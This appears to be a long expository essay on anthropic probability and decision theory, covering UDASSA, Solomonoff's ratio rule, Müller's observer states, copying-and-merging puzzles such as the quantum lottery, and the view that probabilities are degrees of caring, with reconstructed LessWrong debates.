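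The measure also can't be computed exactly, because no general method can determine whether a program that is still running will ever output a given string. Running more programs for longer gives an approximation, but computable approximations based on different machines don't always converge with one another. Someone who relies on them therefore loses the guarantee that made the choice of machine seem harmless.

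### Worlds that no program computes

UDASSA gives no weight to a world that no program can generate. Dai illustrated the problem in *is induction unformalizable?* (2005). Aliens offer to sell humanity black boxes that solve the halting problem. The boxes can tell whether any given program will ever stop, which no ordinary computer can do in every case. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of, and it always works as promised. But the AI that protects Earth from fraud uses UDASSA, so it assigns such boxes zero probability and concludes that the sample has been right by pure luck.

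Using a more powerful kind of machine doesn't solve the problem, because the resulting measure assigns zero to even more powerful machines. Dai tried replacing programs with descriptions in the language of set theory, which covers far more of mathematics. That measure also assigns zero to some things that seem very unlikely but not impossible, such as a device that can decide the truth of every statement in set theory.

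Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, argued that no distribution can be truly universal. Take any distribution P and consider the smallest integer to which P gives a probability below some tiny but easily described threshold. That definition is itself a short description of the integer, so a distribution that favours short descriptions should give the integer a much higher probability than P does.

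Yudkowsky answered that Solomonoff's distribution is meant to predict at least nearly as well as any computable method, which doesn't require assuming that the universe is computable. A program could presumably imitate the brain of someone who believes in the alien boxes, so the mixture already includes that person's predictions. If that program is L bits long, the mixture's total score under the logarithmic rule from Dai's urn can never fall more than L below that person's.

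Dai replied by imagining an opponent that can compute the universal distribution's predictions. At every step it shows the opposite digit, so the distribution always guesses wrong, while a trivial method like "always guess 0" is right infinitely often. Yudkowsky thought that counting right guesses was the wrong test. He expected the distribution to move its probabilities ever closer to 1/2, so that its logarithmic score would fall only a finite amount behind that of someone who treated the digits as tosses of a fair coin. Dai accepted this for predictors that can compute their own probabilities. But a person can also state a probability too small for any practical calculation to determine, and act on it if the prize is large enough. In such a bet, the guarantee about scores no longer ensures that the universal distribution does well.

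Yudkowsky's defence suits a method of prediction better than it suits UDASSA, which uses the measure to determine what one should expect to be observing at all. Still, UDASSA gives every observation some measure, because for any finite string there is a program that contains the string and prints it. A person who watches an alien box give a correct answer therefore has some measure, though possibly far too little if worlds with such boxes exist.

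### How others can change the measure

Someone who wants more measure can try to make their location easier to describe. Suppose it takes 300 bits to give a city's coordinates but only 60 to say "beside the largest monument in the universe". By building that monument, the inhabitants multiply the contribution of their shortest program by 2^240. Rival civilisations would have the same incentive, and each could spend its resources trying to build a larger one. It is hard to believe that a monument could affect what anyone should expect to experience. People can refuse to count monuments if they regard the measure as how much they care about each place, but not if they regard it as a fact about what to expect.

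Simulators can change the measure of other people's observations. Suppose a 400-bit program produces input X in an unsimulated world, where a red light follows. In another world that is easy to describe, a civilisation runs 1,000 simulations of someone with input X and shows each of them a blue light. If each simulation has its own 405-bit program, it has 1/32 of the original's measure, and all the simulations together have 1,000/32 = 31.25 times as much as the original. They supply about 97% of the measure of X, so anyone who uses these shares as probabilities will be nearly certain of seeing blue.

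The simulators could use this to influence decisions in worlds they can't reach. If they want people elsewhere to build a certain machine, they can run simulations in which everyone who builds it is happy with the result. An AI that forecasts by measure would then honestly report that building the machine will probably turn out well, and people in the unsimulated world who followed its advice would do what the simulators want.

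Nobody knows what the simulators want, and different simulators may want opposite things, but this helps only if their influences happen to balance. A better response is to stop choosing actions by the probability that they will seem to go well. A choice in the unsimulated world may affect the whole future of a civilisation, while the same choice in a brief simulation affects very little. An agent that weighs the consequences in each world, as UDT does, can act mainly for the sake of the unsimulated world even if 97% of its measure lies elsewhere. This protects its decisions, but someone who only wants to predict the colour of the light still gets an answer that depends on what the simulators have chosen to simulate.

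### UDT and UDASSA side by side

In his 2024 exchange with Ngo, Dai said he uses UDT to make decisions and UDASSA for unconditional expectations, and that the question of what to expect next still confused him. UDASSA gives one measure to the observation "red, with a memory of X" and another to "blue, with a memory of X", but it doesn't imply that a person who now has input X will go on to have either. That would require a further rule for passing from one observation to the next. *Summary of UDASSA* doesn't supply such a rule. In it, Finney asks whether one is first one information object and then another, but doesn't try to answer.

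Dai was also confused about why the two theories have so little to do with each other, since the choice UDT recommends does not depend on the expectation UDASSA gives.

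## From the present observation to the next one

UDASSA has no rule for passing from one observation to the next, and it needs one even when nobody makes copies. Suppose Ann has input X and Bob has input W, and a minute later one of them sees red and the other sees blue. The measures of all four observations could be the same whether Ann or Bob sees red, so Ann can't use them to work out which colour to expect.

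Ann could divide the measure of the observation "red, with a memory of X" by the measure of X, but the result need not be a probability, because it can exceed 1. In an earlier example, copying a person doubled their measure from 2^(−110) to 2^(−109), which would make this ratio 2. Memories can also be false. If someone implants an exact copy of Ann's memories in a stranger, the stranger remembers X without ever having been Ann.

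### Rules that link two observations

Solomonoff's method of prediction weighs whole histories. Let M(x) be the chance that the output of a random program begins with the string x, whatever comes after it, and let XY be the history in which Y follows X. The ratio rule is

P(Y | X) = M(XY) / M(X)

The probability that the rule gives to Y after X can't be more than 1, because any output that begins with XY also begins with X. If some computable process is producing the observations, the rule's probabilities almost surely approach those of the process as the history gets longer. Müller (2024), in *Algorithmic idealism*, gives the example of a history of n ones in a row. For most values of n, the probability that the next observation is a zero is then roughly 1/n.

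The counting rule starts from the people who will exist later. A successor of X is someone who continues from X in the right way, for instance by remembering X and having been caused by whoever had that input. The rule is

P(Y | X) = number of X's successors who observe Y / number of X's successors

If someone splits a person in two and shows blue to one successor and green to the other, each colour gets 1/2.

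The formula has to change when chance decides how many successors there will be. Jones and Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, derive the new version for an agent called Freya. A random process gives outcome i with probability p_i, after which Freya has n_i successors. Imagine first copying her into a large number N of people, each of whom goes through the process separately. About N × p_i of them get outcome i, so about N × p_i × n_i successors see it. By a principle of indifference that the philosopher Adam Elga defended, Freya should think herself equally likely to be any of the successors. Telling her at the start which of the N people she is shouldn't change her expectations, since they all face the same procedure. The proportions must therefore be the same when there was only one Freya to begin with:

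P(i | X) = n_i × p_i / Σ n_j × p_j

In the two-colour example, this gives red 0.5, the same as SIA, because every instance there has exactly one successor.

The measure rule gives each successor a weight instead of counting them all equally:

P(Y | X) = total measure of X's successors who observe Y / total measure of X's successors

Nate Soares's question about how much one observer becomes another is an informal version of this rule. UDASSA could provide the weights where quantum mechanics doesn't, but those weights would depend on the unknown pointers.

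According to some work on quantum mechanics, these formulas have nothing to measure before a split. *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2014) argues that if a measurement splits Alice into someone who sees "up" and someone who sees "down", the claim "I will see up" has no well-defined probability beforehand, because both are her successors. She can have a credence only after the split but before she looks, and it is then a location credence. *Time, Quantum Mechanics, and Probability* argues that probabilities do make sense before the split, because someone who would expect to survive with one successor has no reason to expect oblivion with two, and so should expect to become one or the other with equal likelihood. The two views differ little in practice if, as the 2014 paper suggests, people who see the result at once should adjust their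 beliefs as if they had first been uncertain for a moment.

### Müller's observer states

In *Law without law*, the physicist Markus Müller (2017) treats the probability of the next observation as basic rather than deriving it from a description of the world. He represents an observer at a given moment by an observer state, a finite string of bits that contains all the observer's memories, conscious or not, and current perceptions. If the state is now x, the next state adds a 0 or a 1 to the end of x, and the ratio rule gives the probability of each.

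Solomonoff used the rule to forecast data generated by a separate process. For Müller, its probabilities are objective chances, not the observer's beliefs, and no further process underlies them. An insect crawling over the edge of a table, for example, has a high chance of soon falling, even if it can't have beliefs about this. Müller tries to derive the external world from the rule. Since the rule favours simple regularities, an observer with a long history will very probably find that their observations continue to fit simple laws, as if they lived in a world that obeyed them.

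One can write the rule as an average over possible processes:

M(y | x) = Σ w_j(x) × m_j(y | x)

Here m_j(y | x) is the probability of y after x according to process j. The weight w_j(x) is large if process j has a short description and made the history x probable. A process that made x improbable loses weight, as a hypothesis does under Bayes' rule. An updateless agent that formed its expectations this way would therefore update on its input, although it could still choose its actions using fixed world weights.

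Müller's theory is a counterexample to Dai's claim that an agent without location credences can't have next-observation credences. In Müller's view, an observer is the state x itself, which occurs in many places, so the observer isn't in a single unknown one of them. Each state that could come next still has a probability.

Müller applies this to Boltzmann brains and gets much the same result as UDASSA. Suppose the universe contains one Bob on a planet and 10^90 Boltzmann brains in exactly his state, each about to see something chaotic. In Müller's theory, what Bob should expect depends on how simply a process can generate his history, not on the number of brains. A process that scans the universe at random for observers is simple, but it has almost no chance of producing Bob's state. A process that searches for that exact state has to contain a full description of it, so it isn't simple.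 Both have negligible weight compared with a process that follows an observer on a planet, so Bob should expect his life to go on as usual.

Like UDASSA, the theory depends on the choice of universal machine. Müller doesn't pick one, and accepts as predictions only what holds for all of them. A suitable machine can give a single bit almost any probability. A long history can overcome this by favouring one process, but in the two-colour example X fits both worlds equally well, so the theory need not give red any particular probability. It explains how a credence about the next observation could exist without a credence about location, but it doesn't supply the number that UDT lacks.

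Müller's approach also has a consequence that many people would count against it. A computer simulation that takes in no information from outside is a mathematical process, and it contributes the same amount to M whether or not anyone runs it. Müller concludes that running such a simulation makes no difference to the people in it, even if they suffer in it, and that switching it off doesn't kill them. But if outsiders interact with the simulation, their choices do affect what its inhabitants are likely to experience, and cruelty to them is wrong in the ordinary way. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) describes the approach as an active research programme, not a settled solution.

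### Copying, merging and deletion

Copying can make the counting rule conflict with other people's expectations. Suppose Freya and her friend Wigner await the toss of a fair coin. If it lands heads, experimenters will turn Freya into 99 people but leave Wigner alone. Under the counting rule, Freya should expect heads with probability 99/100, while Wigner should expect it with probability 1/2, even though they have the same information and will see the same result. Jones and Müller prove that Elga's principle and the assumption about irrelevant information can't both hold if agents with the same theory and the same knowledge must be able to adopt each other's predictions. They suggest the result seems less paradoxical if Freya is asking whether she will find herself in a world where the coin landed heads, which is a question about her and not only about the coin.

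The measure rule avoids the conflict if the copies divide the measure of the person they came from. The 99 successors then have the same total measure as a single successor would, and Freya agrees with Wigner on 1/2. Unequal measures could also help in a case that Müller raises against equal shares, in which someone makes infinitely many copies of a person, each very slightly less like the original than the one before. There is no obvious point at which the copies stop being successors, and infinitely many of them can't have equal positive shares.

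In their example of merging, Jones and Müller imagine that one copy of Freya wakes in a blue room and the other in a green room. Experimenters then erase both copies' memories of the rooms and merge the copies into one person, who wakes in a third room. From either coloured room, the counting rule correctly predicts the third room with certainty. The ratio rule treats "blue, then the third room" and "green, then the third room" as separate histories, although the merged Freya can't tell which of them is hers or whether both are.

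Müller's theory can't yet describe this case. Each new state consists of the old one plus one bit, so his observers never forget anything. Müller would like to allow transitions to states that contain less information, but doesn't know how to define their probabilities. Sleeping Beauty and the absent-minded driver also forget, so the theory doesn't cover them either.

Deletion raises the question of whether a person can expect to see nothing. Suppose that a machine tosses a fair coin, shows the person the result and then, on heads, destroys them. The counting and measure rules consider only successors, all of whom remember tails, so the person should be certain that a minute later they will remember tails. In the ratio rule, some programs output X and then nothing more, so the measures of the possible continuations can add up to less than M(X). One could treat the missing part as the probability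 of no further observation. Müller instead rescales the probabilities of the next bit so that they add up to 1, which means that every observer state has a next one.

Müller calls the result subjective immortality. If a meteorite has a 99% chance of killing Bob, his friend Alice should expect to see him die, but Bob will go on to some other state. This doesn't necessarily mean Bob should expect the meteorite to miss, because when his chance of surviving in Alice's world is too small, other processes may determine what he experiences next. Müller speculates that this would involve a great loss of memory, which, again, the theory can't describe.

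### Winning the lottery by copying oneself

Yudkowsky's puzzle in *The Anthropic Trilemma* combines copying and merging. A person who runs as a computer program buys a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning. The draw is a quantum event, so every ticket wins in some branch of the universe. The person pauses the program before the draw. If the ticket wins, the computer makes a trillion copies of the program, runs them for ten seconds so that they see they have won, and then merges them into one. If the ticket loses, the program resumes.

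Under the counting rule, winning has a weight of 10^(−9) × 10^12 = 1,000 after five seconds, against about 1 for losing. The person should therefore expect to see a win with probability 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. Each winner has one successor after the merger, who also remembers winning. Going from one stage to the next gives

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.999

for having won after fifteen seconds. With a little extra computing power, it seems, one can win the lottery in one's own experience, though nobody else would notice anything unusual.

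Applying the counting rule directly to the later time gives a different answer. After fifteen seconds, winning and losing branches each contain one person, so the probability of having won is one in a billion. When Yudkowsky put the puzzle to Bostrom, Bostrom suggested expecting to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. This suggestion gives up the chain rule of probability, which finds the chance of a later event by multiplying the chance of each possible earlier event by the chance of the later event given it, then adding the results. The counting rule alone doesn't determine which calculation to use, because it doesn't specify how far ahead "next" is.

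One could keep the chain rule and still have few winners at the end by treating the merger as the death of all but one copy. Someone who had just seen a win should then be almost certain of seeing nothing after the ten seconds. But each copy's memories and personality continue in the merged person, so it is hard to see what would have died.

Yudkowsky points out that the puzzle doesn't arise for quantum branching. If a person splits into a trillion quantum branches that later recombine, the total measure stays the same. If measure worked this way for computer copies, the chance of winning would stay at one in a billion. But he doesn't see how to set up such a rule for programs, since the total number of processors can change and someone can reassign processors from one mind to another.

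The ratio rule always obeys the chain rule, because

M(XYZ)/M(X) = M(XY)/M(X) × M(XYZ)/M(XY)

It therefore rules out Bostrom's pair of answers, but it doesn't by itself rule out winning by copying. A program that follows the person forward through time needs about 40 extra bits to pick out one of a trillion copies, so copying doesn't change the odds of winning. A program that first locates a copy and then reconstructs its past might need no more bits for each winner than for the loser, and then the copies could make winning likely.

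In Müller's theory, a trillion identical copies are one observer state in a trillion places, so neither copying nor merging them changes anything. If the person's history is long enough for the chances to match those of physics, the chance of winning is still one in a billion. Yudkowsky anticipated this kind of answer and suggested showing each copy a slightly different scene, then making the copies forget the difference before merging them. The different scenes only divide the winner's chance among more states, but Müller's theory has no account of the forgetting.

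| Rule | Won after 5 seconds | Won after 15 seconds | Assumption it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, one stage at a time | 0.999 | 0.999 | Copying after the draw can't change one's chance of winning |
| Counting, directly to each time | 0.999 | 1 in a billion | The chain rule |
| Measure, shared among copies | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | Every copy has as much weight as someone with no copies |
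| Ratio, following the person forward | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | Every copy has as much weight as someone with no copies |
| Müller's theory, identical copies | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | The number of copies matters |

A person can also reject every row by denying that anything connects someone's present experience to one later experience more than to another. Yudkowsky was reluctant to do this, since it would imply that a selfish person could jump off a cliff without fear because somebody else would hit the ground.

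### Whether long-run frequencies could settle the matter

In the comments on *Subjective anticipation as a decision process* in 2011, Slepnev (cousin_it) and Dai discussed whether an experiment could decide between these rules. Slepnev argued that at least some of these problems must have definite answers, because someone who took part in many copying experiments would observe some long-run frequency. He said he had no idea what that frequency would be, or whether it would depend on things like the thickness of the silicon in the computers. Dai replied that he could already say, from the outside, which observers would remember which frequencies, and asked what an experiment could add.

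Suppose that experimenters split Freya, show blue to one successor and green to the other, and repeat this with everyone for ten rounds, producing 1,024 people. One will have seen only blue, 252 will have seen each colour five times, and everyone can work this out in advance. Most of the 1,024 will have seen blue between four and six times, but this supports a probability of 1/2 only if everyone counts equally. If each blue successor instead has nine times the weight of the green one, the eleven people who saw blue at least nine times have about 74% of the total weight. Each rule gives most of the weight to people whose records confirm it.

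Freya's own record could still be evidence for her. If she has a real chance of becoming each successor, a sequence with five blues and five greens is about 165 times as probable when the chance of blue is 1/2 as when it is 0.9. If she remembers such a sequence, she has a reason to favor 1/2 over 0.9. An outsider who talks to her learns nothing from the record, because the outsider already knew that somebody would have it. If there is no real chance of becoming each successor, the record isn't evidence about such a chance for Freya either.

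Dai also doubted that the frequencies would be relevant to decisions. In his thought experiment, each round starts with a subject called A0. Experimenters make two copies, B0 and C0, and all three guess "A" or "not A" without knowing their labels. They then learn their labels, and the experimenters make one more copy of each, called A1, B1 and C1. Each new copy gets a cake if the person it was copied from guessed correctly. At the end of the round, the experimenters delete everyone except A0, who goes on to the next round.

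The surviving A0 remembers being A every time, a frequency of 1. But guessing "A" feeds only A1, while guessing "not A" feeds both B1 and C1. Someone who trusted the survivor's record would guess "A" every time, producing 100 cakes over a hundred rounds instead of the 200 they would get by guessing "not A".

Slepnev called it cheating to change the frequency by killing observers. He compared it to repeatedly tossing a coin and killing the subject whenever it lands heads. Before each toss it seems right to expect heads with probability 1/2, but the survivors remember mostly tails. Slepnev said he would get a different result if he could resurrect the dead and include them in the poll.

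The result also depends on how one conducts the poll. With the deadly coin, half of the subjects see heads at once, a quarter see one tails first, an eighth see two, and so on. If one pools all the tosses that anyone saw, half are heads. If one works out the frequency of heads for each subject and averages these figures, the answer is

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1/3 + … = ln 2

or about 0.69. In Dai's experiment, he pointed out, averaging the personal frequencies still gives 1 in the long run even if the dead are included. Most of those who die do so in late rounds, after being A many times. Leaving out the extra copies who eat the cakes, the average is already about 0.95 after a hundred rounds. Slepnev preferred to count every occasion on which someone learns a label, which makes the frequency of A 1/3. He got the same figure by imagining that each observer has a fixed amount of "reality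 fluid" that splits equally among copies and disappears when they die, but he allowed that both methods might be wrong.

Nesov thought there was no single frequency to find, since different instances of an agent see different sequences, some of them very strange. Slepnev objected that tossing a coin also splits observers, in a sense, yet people who toss coins see stable frequencies. Nesov answered that the people who see normal frequencies have far more weight in the prior, the weighting of possibilities before any observation, and admitted that this justification was circular. Slepnev asked whether this prior was part of his mind or part of the world. If it was part of his mind, he wanted to know what to change there to win the lottery. If it was part of the world, it seemed to be reality fluid under another name. Nesov replied that reality is what one ought to expect, whatever one's mind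 actually expects, so altering his mind would not help.

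## Replacing credences with degrees of caring

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (December 2009), Dai had already considered Slepnev's question of whether the prior belongs to the mind or to the world, and leaned towards the mind. On that view, a world's weight measures how much the agent cares about what happens there. It is then not odd for an agent in the two-colour example to keep a weight of 0.9 on world A after seeing blue, since people can care a great deal about others they will never meet.

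### Four readings of the same number

Dai compared four accounts of what the weights on possible worlds represent. Applied to world A, with its weight of 0.9, they come out like this:

| Which worlds are real | What A's 0.9 represents | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Only one | The agent's belief that A is the real world | Nobody knows what makes one world real, and most possible worlds contain no life |
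| All | The agent's belief that it is in A | Before observing anything, it has no reason to favour any world, yet the weights can't all be equal |
| All, to different degrees | How real A is (its "reality fluid") | Nobody knows what determines the degrees |
| All | How much the agent cares about A | The amounts seem arbitrary |

Equal weights would be the natural way to express total ignorance, but they cause problems when there are infinitely many worlds. If there is one world for every whole number, equal weights fail just as equal shares did for infinitely many rooms. If the worlds form a continuous range, the weights depend on how we label the worlds. If we label each world with a number x between 0 and 1, an even spread gives half of the weight to the worlds where x is below 1/2. If we relabel each world with x², those same worlds have labels below 1/4, so an even spread gives them only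 a quarter of the weight.

Any other choice builds in information. For instance, a universal distribution depends on the choice of a universal machine, and Dai asked where the information in that choice came from. Evolution could have built some information into people's genes, but Dai thought this information is trustworthy only to the extent that evolution works like Bayesian updating, and then the same question arises about the weights evolution started from.

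All four readings therefore involve something arbitrary. Dai leaned towards the fourth, where arbitrariness is least of a problem, because a belief about which world is real ought to rest on something, while people are free to value whatever they like. But he also saw that this reading adds another hard problem to those already classed as "values", where it may never be solved.

### Why choices can't separate a weight from a utility

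Moving from beliefs to caring need not change any decision. An updateless agent uses a world's weight only to multiply the utilities there, so if one multiplies the weight by k and divides those utilities by k, the product stays the same. In the two-colour example,

0.9 × U(A) + 0.1 × U(B) = 0.5 × 1.8 × U(A) + 0.5 × 0.2 × U(B)

An agent that uses the left side seems to think that A is nine times as likely as B, while one that uses the right side seems to think they are equally likely but that what happens in A matters nine times as much. The two agents always make the same choices, so no experiment on their behaviour could show which description is correct. One can determine how much of the weight is probability and how much is caring by assuming that some prize, such as a distant happy planet, is worth the same in every world, but that is itself an assumption about what the agent values.

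Armstrong similarly concludes that anticipation belongs in the utility function. On this view, anticipating red more than blue means giving more importance to the later selves who see red.

A commenter on Dai's post found the interpretation bizarre. Someone who cares about living until tomorrow does not give zero probability to dying first. If they gave zero weight to the worlds where they die, they would have no reason to avoid stepping in front of a bus. The objection shows that "care" can refer to either a weight or a utility. A weight measures how much it matters to the agent how things go in a world, while a utility measures how well they go. People who want to live give a low utility to being hit by a bus, and they look both ways because they also give substantial weight to the worlds where a bus is coming.

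### Updating as indifference

An agent that sets the probability of some worlds to zero makes the same choices as if it had stopped caring about them. So we can also interpret ordinary updating as the agent no longer caring about any world in which it doesn't exist with its present experience, without supposing that it has ruled those worlds out.

Indifference comes in degrees, so an agent can fall between the two extremes. Suppose an agent in counterfactual mugging sees heads and keeps a fraction c of its original concern for the tails world. Paying loses $100 in the heads world and gains $10,000 in the tails world, so the agent pays if 10,000 × c > 100, or c > 0.01. If the reward were only $101, c would have to be above about 0.99. An agent with c = 0.5 would pay in the first case but not in the second.

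Complete indifference to worlds that contain nobody with one's own present experience is an odd attitude for anyone who isn't selfish. If a stranger's suffering matters, it is hard to see why it should stop mattering in those worlds. Such indifference also doesn't settle the two-colour example. Both worlds contain X and so keep their weights, and the agent must still decide how much its copies matter.

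Another commenter asked Dai what certainty is if weights represent caring. An altruist might see a coin land tails and still care about the worlds where it landed heads, yet they would surely be almost certain that it landed tails in their own world. The commenter suggested that a probability might combine how much one cares about a world with how much one can influence it. That fits the ordinary case, where nothing the altruist does after seeing tails affects the heads worlds.

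Defining a credence as caring multiplied by influence fails in counterfactual mugging, where an agent that sees heads can still influence the tails world. Under this definition, the agent would have a high credence in tails while looking at a coin that shows heads. Caring and influence explain why the agent pays, but their product is not a belief about the agent's surroundings.

### Caring about the branches of a quantum world

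Philosophers of physics have discussed a similar replacement. Take Alice again, with one successor who sees "up" and one who sees "down", and suppose quantum mechanics gives their branches weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Hilary Greaves argued in 2004 that if Alice knows all this, she has nothing to be uncertain about before the measurement, because both results will occur. She still has to decide how to provide for two future people, and Greaves proposed that the branch weights should determine how much she cares about each.

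Suppose Alice can buy a ticket that pays $1 to the successor who sees "up", and that both successors bear its cost. She breaks even at 80 cents because she weights the "up" successor's $1 by 0.8. A person who expects a single result, with an 80% chance of "up", would break even at the same price. Alice can therefore make every decision that normally requires a credence about her next observation without having such a credence.

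Greaves's caring measure is less arbitrary than Dai's because its numbers come from physics. One commenter on Dai's post hoped to use this to limit what people can choose to care about, since only the standard quantum weights divide the branches consistently. Another pointed out that there are infinitely many possible worlds where quantum mechanics is false. The first commenter had never seen even an attempt to explain how to weigh a quantum world against those worlds.

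### Caring more about simple worlds

The researcher Scott Garrabrant defended the fourth reading in 2014. In his version, all mathematically possible worlds exist and no measure makes some more real than others, but he cares more about the simple ones. Benya's reply, *I like simplicity, but not THAT much* (2014), gives a mostly sympathetic account of how this would work.

In one mathematically possible continuation of the present, purple pumpkins are about to fall from the sky, and someone with exactly your memories will see them. On Garrabrant's view, you should still plan for an ordinary afternoon, because a world with a special exception for pumpkins takes longer to describe and so you care about it less. If your degree of caring halves with every extra bit of description, and the exception takes 20 bits, you care about the pumpkin world about a millionth as much as the ordinary one. You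 therefore make the same plans as you would if the pumpkins were improbable.

Benya found one consequence unsettling. Suppose physicists discover a simple law that agrees with all their experiments. The law alone might produce a history without orchids, in which case our world needs an intervention to add them. Or the law alone might produce our world, and the history without orchids needs an intervention to remove them. People in both worlds would run the same experiments, find the same law, and assume that it alone accounts for their world. Someone who sees an orderly world therefore can't conclude that it is simple. On Garrabrant's view, they should act as if it is, because that policy does the most good in the worlds they care about most.

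#### Whether it is fair to favour simple worlds

The commenter kokotajlod called this "physics racism". He argued that Garrabrant would probably have thought every world equally important before anyone worried about measures, and would think so again if someone proved that an objective measure favours simplicity. Garrabrant answered that he was trying to treat all worlds equally, but that this has no meaning for infinitely many worlds until one chooses a measure.

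Garrabrant gave a model in which caring equally about all strings of bits means caring more about simpler universes. The model represents each universe by an infinite string that begins with a program. A 10-bit program stands at the start of one string in 1,024, while a 30-bit program stands at the start of about one in a billion, so the simpler program gets about a million times as much care. But Garrabrant noted that many programs never read the rest of their string, so the extra strings describe exactly the same events. A million repetitions of one good thing may not be worth as much as a million different good things, though he wondered whether that intuition holds only within a single universe.

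If Garrabrant later discovered an objective measure, he would use it in place of his own rather than multiply the two, which would count simplicity twice.

#### Whether anyone cares about simplicity that much

Benya tested the proposal with another strange event, in which a bell rings and a voice that everyone on Earth can hear announces that all mathematical worlds exist and none is more real than another. Someone could plan to act as if existence is a real difference between worlds until something this disorderly happens, and to follow Garrabrant only afterwards. This plan would be silly for someone who really cared about worlds in proportion to their simplicity, because it postpones the right policy until an event that occurs only in worlds with almost no weight.

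Yet the plan seemed rather good to Benya. A world with one obviously disorderly event still seems fairly simple in human terms, even if a program for it must be much longer, and Benya cared about it only somewhat less. Being wrong about which worlds exist could also have very bad consequences. Benya thought that all worlds probably exist without a measure, but concluded that the alternatives were still worth investigating.

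Dai added a reason not to treat simplicity as the correct standard. The original case for a universal prior was that it can't differ too much from the right prior, whatever that is. Values may be similar. A human brain contains a finite amount of information, so the way a person distributes care can't be too far from some universal distribution. An agent that used such a distribution would therefore look fairly reasonable to us even if it had the wrong values. Dai thought progress would require a better understanding of what it means for people to have particular values, or for certain values to be the ones they should have.

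### Wishful thinking

If weights are values, it seems that people could choose convenient ones. A commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* noted that the simplicity prior of science allows many horrible events, including his own death. A prior on which everything goes as he wants would be more pleasant, and if there is no fact about which world is real, it is unclear why he should not adopt it.

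Dai answered that the commenter also cares about worlds where things go badly and wants his decisions to make them better. He said people refrain from adopting the pleasant prior for the same reason they don't change their utility function to give everything infinite utility. Dai then asked whether the commenter would put all his money into lottery tickets if a watertight argument showed that all possible worlds are real. If not, Dai argued, he already cares more about simple worlds. Dai thought actual wishful thinking happens because the brain rewards itself for expecting good things, even when the expectation comes from faulty reasoning.

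The commenter granted that this was a good point but also objected that he had tried wishing when he was younger and it had failed. If wishes come true in some worlds, he had evidence that he didn't live in them. He took his memories as a sign that his experience would continue to follow the simplicity prior, and remarked that this is close to saying only one simple world is real.

An agent with fixed caring weights can also respond to this evidence. If it gives some weight to worlds where wishes have always come true and some to worlds where they never do, its best policy may be to try wishing and stop if nothing happens, because after a failure its actions affect only worlds where wishing fails. But an agent that cares mainly about worlds where wishes have failed so far and will work from tomorrow will keep wishing, however many times it has failed. Its memories can't correct it, because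 they would be the same in worlds where wishes never work. Someone who treats the weights as beliefs can call this agent's prior unreasonable, but on the caring view it has unusual values and makes no mistake.

Kokotajlod raised a similar objection to Garrabrant's view. Suppose that everything physically possible happens somewhere, and that a man believes a teapot orbits between Mars and Jupiter. Infinitely many of his copies live in solar systems with such a teapot, and he could defend his belief by saying that those are the copies he cares about. Garrabrant conceded that no objective principle separates the man's position from his own. He compared his view to his conviction that killing is bad. He can't derive that conviction from an objective principle either, but he doesn't hold it any less firmly as a result.

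Kokotajlod then applied the idea to science, imagining two groups that use different simplicity priors and disagree about the result of a large collider experiment. When the result comes in, the losing group says that it apparently lives in a more complicated world than it had hoped, and that it has nothing to retract because it never predicted anything. If the weights are values, the losers need not regard their original bets as worse than the winners', though an agent can still adopt a policy of betting differently after each result.

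Nesov proposed that people favour simplicity because evolution eliminated minds that expected the unprecedented, leaving minds that expect patterns to continue. He acknowledged relying on his own preference for simplicity when he chose this explanation over one in which magic produced such minds in strange worlds.

Dai accepted that choosing the weights would become a question for moral philosophy, as choosing a utility function already is. When someone asked how there could be arguments about what to prefer, he replied that he didn't know what many of his preferences should be, and that the only way he could think of to find out was to listen to arguments. He admitted that arguments in moral philosophy are generally much weaker than arguments about rationality.

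### A game in which fixed weights seem to learn

*UDT can learn anthropic probabilities* (Slepnev, 2018) shows that an agent with a fixed way of caring can behave as if it were learning which rule for self-location is correct. In Slepnev's game, an event with odds of 1 to N turns the player into N² copies, and otherwise nothing happens. Beforehand, the player chooses between a bet that pays a dollar for each copy if the event happens and one that pays a dollar if it doesn't.

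Let N be 10. The event has probability 1/11 and leaves 100 copies, so under SIA the odds of being copied are 100 × 1/11 to 1 × 10/11, or 10 to 1. Under SSA the number of copies doesn't matter, so the odds are 10 to 1 against being copied. Everyone who exists at the end of a round plays the next one and remembers all the earlier rounds.

#### The version with a hidden coin

Slepnev first considers an ordinary game with a single player. A fair coin, which the player never sees, determines whether a random number generator follows SSA or SIA for the whole game. In each round, the generator determines whether the player "becomes" one of the copies or someone who wasn't copied.

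Being copied is ten times as probable if the generator follows SIA, and not being copied is ten times as probable if it follows SSA. After five copyings and three non-copyings, the odds for SIA are therefore

10⁵ / 10³ = 100 to 1

The player should give SIA a credence of 100/101 and expect to be copied in the next round with probability

100/101 × 10/11 + 1/101 × 1/11 = 1,001/1,111

or about 0.90.

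#### The version with real copies

The real game is only a branching tree of copies, with no hidden coin and nothing to learn from a generator. Slepnev's updateless agent weights the welfare of each copy at the end of the game by the average of that copy's SSA and SIA weights, and it never changes this formula.

Take the people who remember some particular sequence of five copyings and three non-copyings. Together they have a weight of 10⁵/11⁸ under SIA and 10³/11⁸ under SSA. Whatever they choose will affect only their own descendants, who inherit the same imbalance. Leaving out the common factors, a dollar for everyone who gets copied next is worth

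100 × 10 + 1 × 1 = 1,001

and a dollar for everyone who doesn't is worth

100 × 1 + 1 × 10 = 110

They bet on being copied, at the same odds as the player in the hidden-coin game. People with the opposite record, three copyings and five non-copyings, make the opposite bet. Everyone uses the same formula, but people with different records affect different descendants, whom the two rules weight differently. An updateless agent handles ordinary evidence in the same way.

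The starting shares matter less as the record grows. If the agent had put 99.9% of its caring on SSA, the record of five and three would leave SSA ahead by about 10 to 1, but a record with four more copyings than non-copyings would put SIA ahead by the same margin. The method also works with other views about survival. When a commenter proposed that only the original body counts as the same person, Slepnev answered that one could give that view a third of the weight.

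#### What the agent has learned

Slepnev was pleased that a person's temptation to "update in favour of SIA" after many copyings is rational under UDT. He hoped that past changes in the Earth's population might already favour one rule, which would undermine the common view on LessWrong that no answer is uniquely right. He also acknowledged that one can't tell from a neutral standpoint what the agent is learning.

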